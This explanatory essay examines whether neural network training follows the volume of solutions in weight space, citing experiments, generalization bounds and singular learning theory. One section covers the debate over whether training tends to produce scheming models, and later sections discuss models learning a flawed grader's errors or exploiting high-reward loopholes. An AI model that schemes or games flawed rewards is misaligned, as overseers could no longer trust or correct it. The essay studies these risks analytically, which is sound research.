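| Fashion MNIST, base | 31.7% | 58.8% | 62.1% | 76.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper | 32.4% | 53.6% | 61.5% | 72.8% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| Fashion MNIST, wider | 33.4% | 61.2% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 68.1% | 79.6% |

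Gradient descent led by 21 to 30 points with 30 images, but by only 5 to 14 points with 600. SGD with small batches gave similar results. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate.

The trend is less clear if we compare errors instead of accuracy. On MNIST, the base network drawn at random made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two MNIST networks, but it fell for all three on Fashion MNIST. Any two methods that improve with data will get closer in percentage points as they approach 100% accuracy, so part of the convergence is little evidence about volume.

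Even at 600 images, the second premise is not literally true. The number of networks that fit the training set drops very quickly on either side of the most common accuracy, and the drop is faster with larger training sets. Networks with 88.5% accuracy must therefore be extremely rare among those that fit, yet gradient descent reaches that accuracy on average. Binary weights are also hard to train by gradients, and a better training method might widen the gap again, as a better initialization did for Peleg and Hein.

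### Why random draws generalize at all

A random network that fits 600 images of the ten digits and gets 75% of new ones right still does far better than chance. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias and consider volume a poor explanation by itself, because whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the new examples used to test it, unlike the distribution of functions that random weights produce.

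A standard argument connects simplicity bias to guess and check. Suppose a share p of all weight settings computes the true function. Guess and check would then need about 1/p draws to find it, so a bad network has only about 1/p chances to get in first. A network that is wrong on a share ε of examples fits n random ones with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that one of them gets through is at most about

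(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε is 10%, this is less than 1 in 100,000 once n reaches 2,300. A function with a minuscule share of the volume can therefore still prevail if there are enough examples to rule out the alternatives.

By the same argument, more data eliminates only networks that get some training examples wrong. If all the cows stand on grass, a grass detector gets every cow photograph right, whether there are a hundred or a million. Only a small share of the volume would make training less likely to find it.

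Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this result for deep networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the true function. A larger network, of width W and depth D, can contain the small one in a huge number of ways, since many of its other weights are free to vary. A randomly drawn large network that fits n examples then has an error rate of at most about

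wdWD/n

leaving out logarithms and some constants. Doubling the width W doubles this limit, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

The guarantee also covers the case where an adversary corrupts some of the labels and the random network must still fit them. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the error rate is at most about Wε in networks of width W whose depth grows with the dataset. At a width of 100, even without the factors omitted here, this bound reaches 100% once 1% of the labels are wrong, so it no longer limits the error rate.

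The "true function" in these theorems is whatever produced the uncorrupted labels. If a flawed grader produced those labels and a small network can imitate it, the randomly drawn network will tend to learn the grader's flaws. Simplicity can favor other unwelcome traits too. Slides by Chiang and colleagues show two decision boundaries, one with over 10,000 times the volume of the other, and raise the possibility that volume itself makes image classifiers easy to fool.

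Studies disagree on how width and depth affect random draws. Peleg and Hein found that extra width made no difference and extra depth hurt. In the binary networks, width helped and depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network.

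### The argument over misaligned solutions

The debate about AI alignment has mostly been about goals, and nobody knows how to measure their volume. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), replies to a report by Joe Carlsmith, who argued that training is more likely to produce a model that schemes than one that doesn't. His reason was that many different goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well.

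Belrose and Pope object that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. The same principle predicts that networks will memorize, as in their example of four-digit addition. They cite the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues to rule out the reply that networks can't represent bad solutions. They also argue that the known biases in what networks learn make schemers less likely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, but a schemer has to change its behavior completely on subtle signs that it could misbehave without being caught. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

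Several respondents agree that counting functions equally is wrong but argue that a corrected count is still worrying. One of them is Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. As a later commenter summarizes his reply, a simple specification leaves many bits free, so more settings of the weights implement it. This weighted count correctly predicts that networks generalize. The commenter argues that it still doesn't favor the intended goal, because a capable schemer can behave well in training whatever its goal is. A specification of helpfulness then competes with every other goal, including many that are shorter to write down. The commenter concedes that scheming takes extra computation, which counts against it if training favors fast programs as well as short ones.

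Another commenter doubted that the corrected argument involves counting at all. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also described a program trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. In principle the program could have learned a strange rule that also fit those games, but it learned the intended one.

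That example supports Belrose and Pope's point that training doesn't pick arbitrary rules. It gives less support to the protection argument, because the program did learn the wrong rule when both rules fitted. New data then removed that rule by giving it a lower score.

*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random in the disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify the procedure, and counting goals, functions or weights are likewise different procedures. A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of goals under almost any reasonable procedure. The post's author answered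 that legs would be just as rare among randomly generated animals at least as clever as mice, but evolution readily produces them.

For neural networks, the distribution of starting weights does specify a procedure. Guess and check follows that procedure, but the experiments above found that SGD doesn't. So even an exact measurement of the volume of misaligned solutions would not give the probability that training produces one.

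### Many small regions

Even if training did follow volume, we would need to compare total volumes, and, as Fan and colleagues pointed out, many small regions can together have more volume than a large one. On the description-length account, each extra bit a solution needs halves its volume. If there are 2ᵏ unintended solutions and each needs b more bits than the intended one, their combined volume is 2^(k − b) times the intended solution's. For example, if each has about a thousandth of the intended solution's volume (b = 10) and there are about a million of them (k = 20), together they have about a thousand times its volume.

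Arbitrary solutions are numerous, but each has little volume, and these two effects largely cancel. In the DSprites experiment, 3^78 labellings, or about 2^124, fit the training data. Storing one of them as a list takes 124 bits, which shrinks its volume by a factor of about 2^124. All the lists together therefore have about as much volume as a single solution that needs only the machinery for storing and reading a list. The color rule has more volume than all the lists combined if it takes fewer bits than that machinery. The difference is far larger if the network also uses several bits to store each bit of a list.

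Loopholes that follow a simple rule don't require the model to memorize a list, so they lack the reduction in volume that could offset their number. A training task might have one such loophole or thousands, and none of these experiments measured how many.

### A better score against a smaller volume

All the tests with random weights compare solutions that fit the training data perfectly, but when labels are wrong or rewards are flawed, the unintended solution scores better than the intended one. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* says singular learning theory treats this as a trade-off between broader minima with moderate loss and narrower minima with lower loss.

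The trade-off follows from the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how fast the volume around a minimum shrinks as the permitted loss falls. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner tolerates an excess loss of about 1/n, and the volume within that tolerance is proportional to n^(−λ). The probability of a region is then roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

where L is the average loss per example at the minimum. The penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to n, but the penalty for a larger λ grows only with its logarithm.

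Suppose a loophole has a loss 0.005 lower than the intended rule but a coefficient 4,000 higher. With a million examples, the lower loss favors the loophole by a factor of e^5,000, but the larger volume favors the rule by about e^55,000, so the rule is favored overall. With 100 million examples, the factors are e^500,000 for the loophole and about e^74,000 for the rule. The loophole becomes favored overall at around 13 million examples.

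This assumes that the loophole is a single fixed solution, like a trick that works on a flawed grader. But memorizing wrong labels requires storing each new one, and λ grows with the dataset. So in this theory, more data can make memorizing less likely and a simple, high-reward exploit more likely.

SGD can be less likely or more likely to find a loophole than the theory predicts. It may stop at an adequate solution near its starting point and never reach a loophole that scores better. Gradient descent also can't settle in a loophole that is sharper than the 2/η limit, even if the loophole scores higher. But if the loophole is easier to learn than the intended rule, SGD may reach it long before there is enough data for its better score to outweigh its smaller volume.
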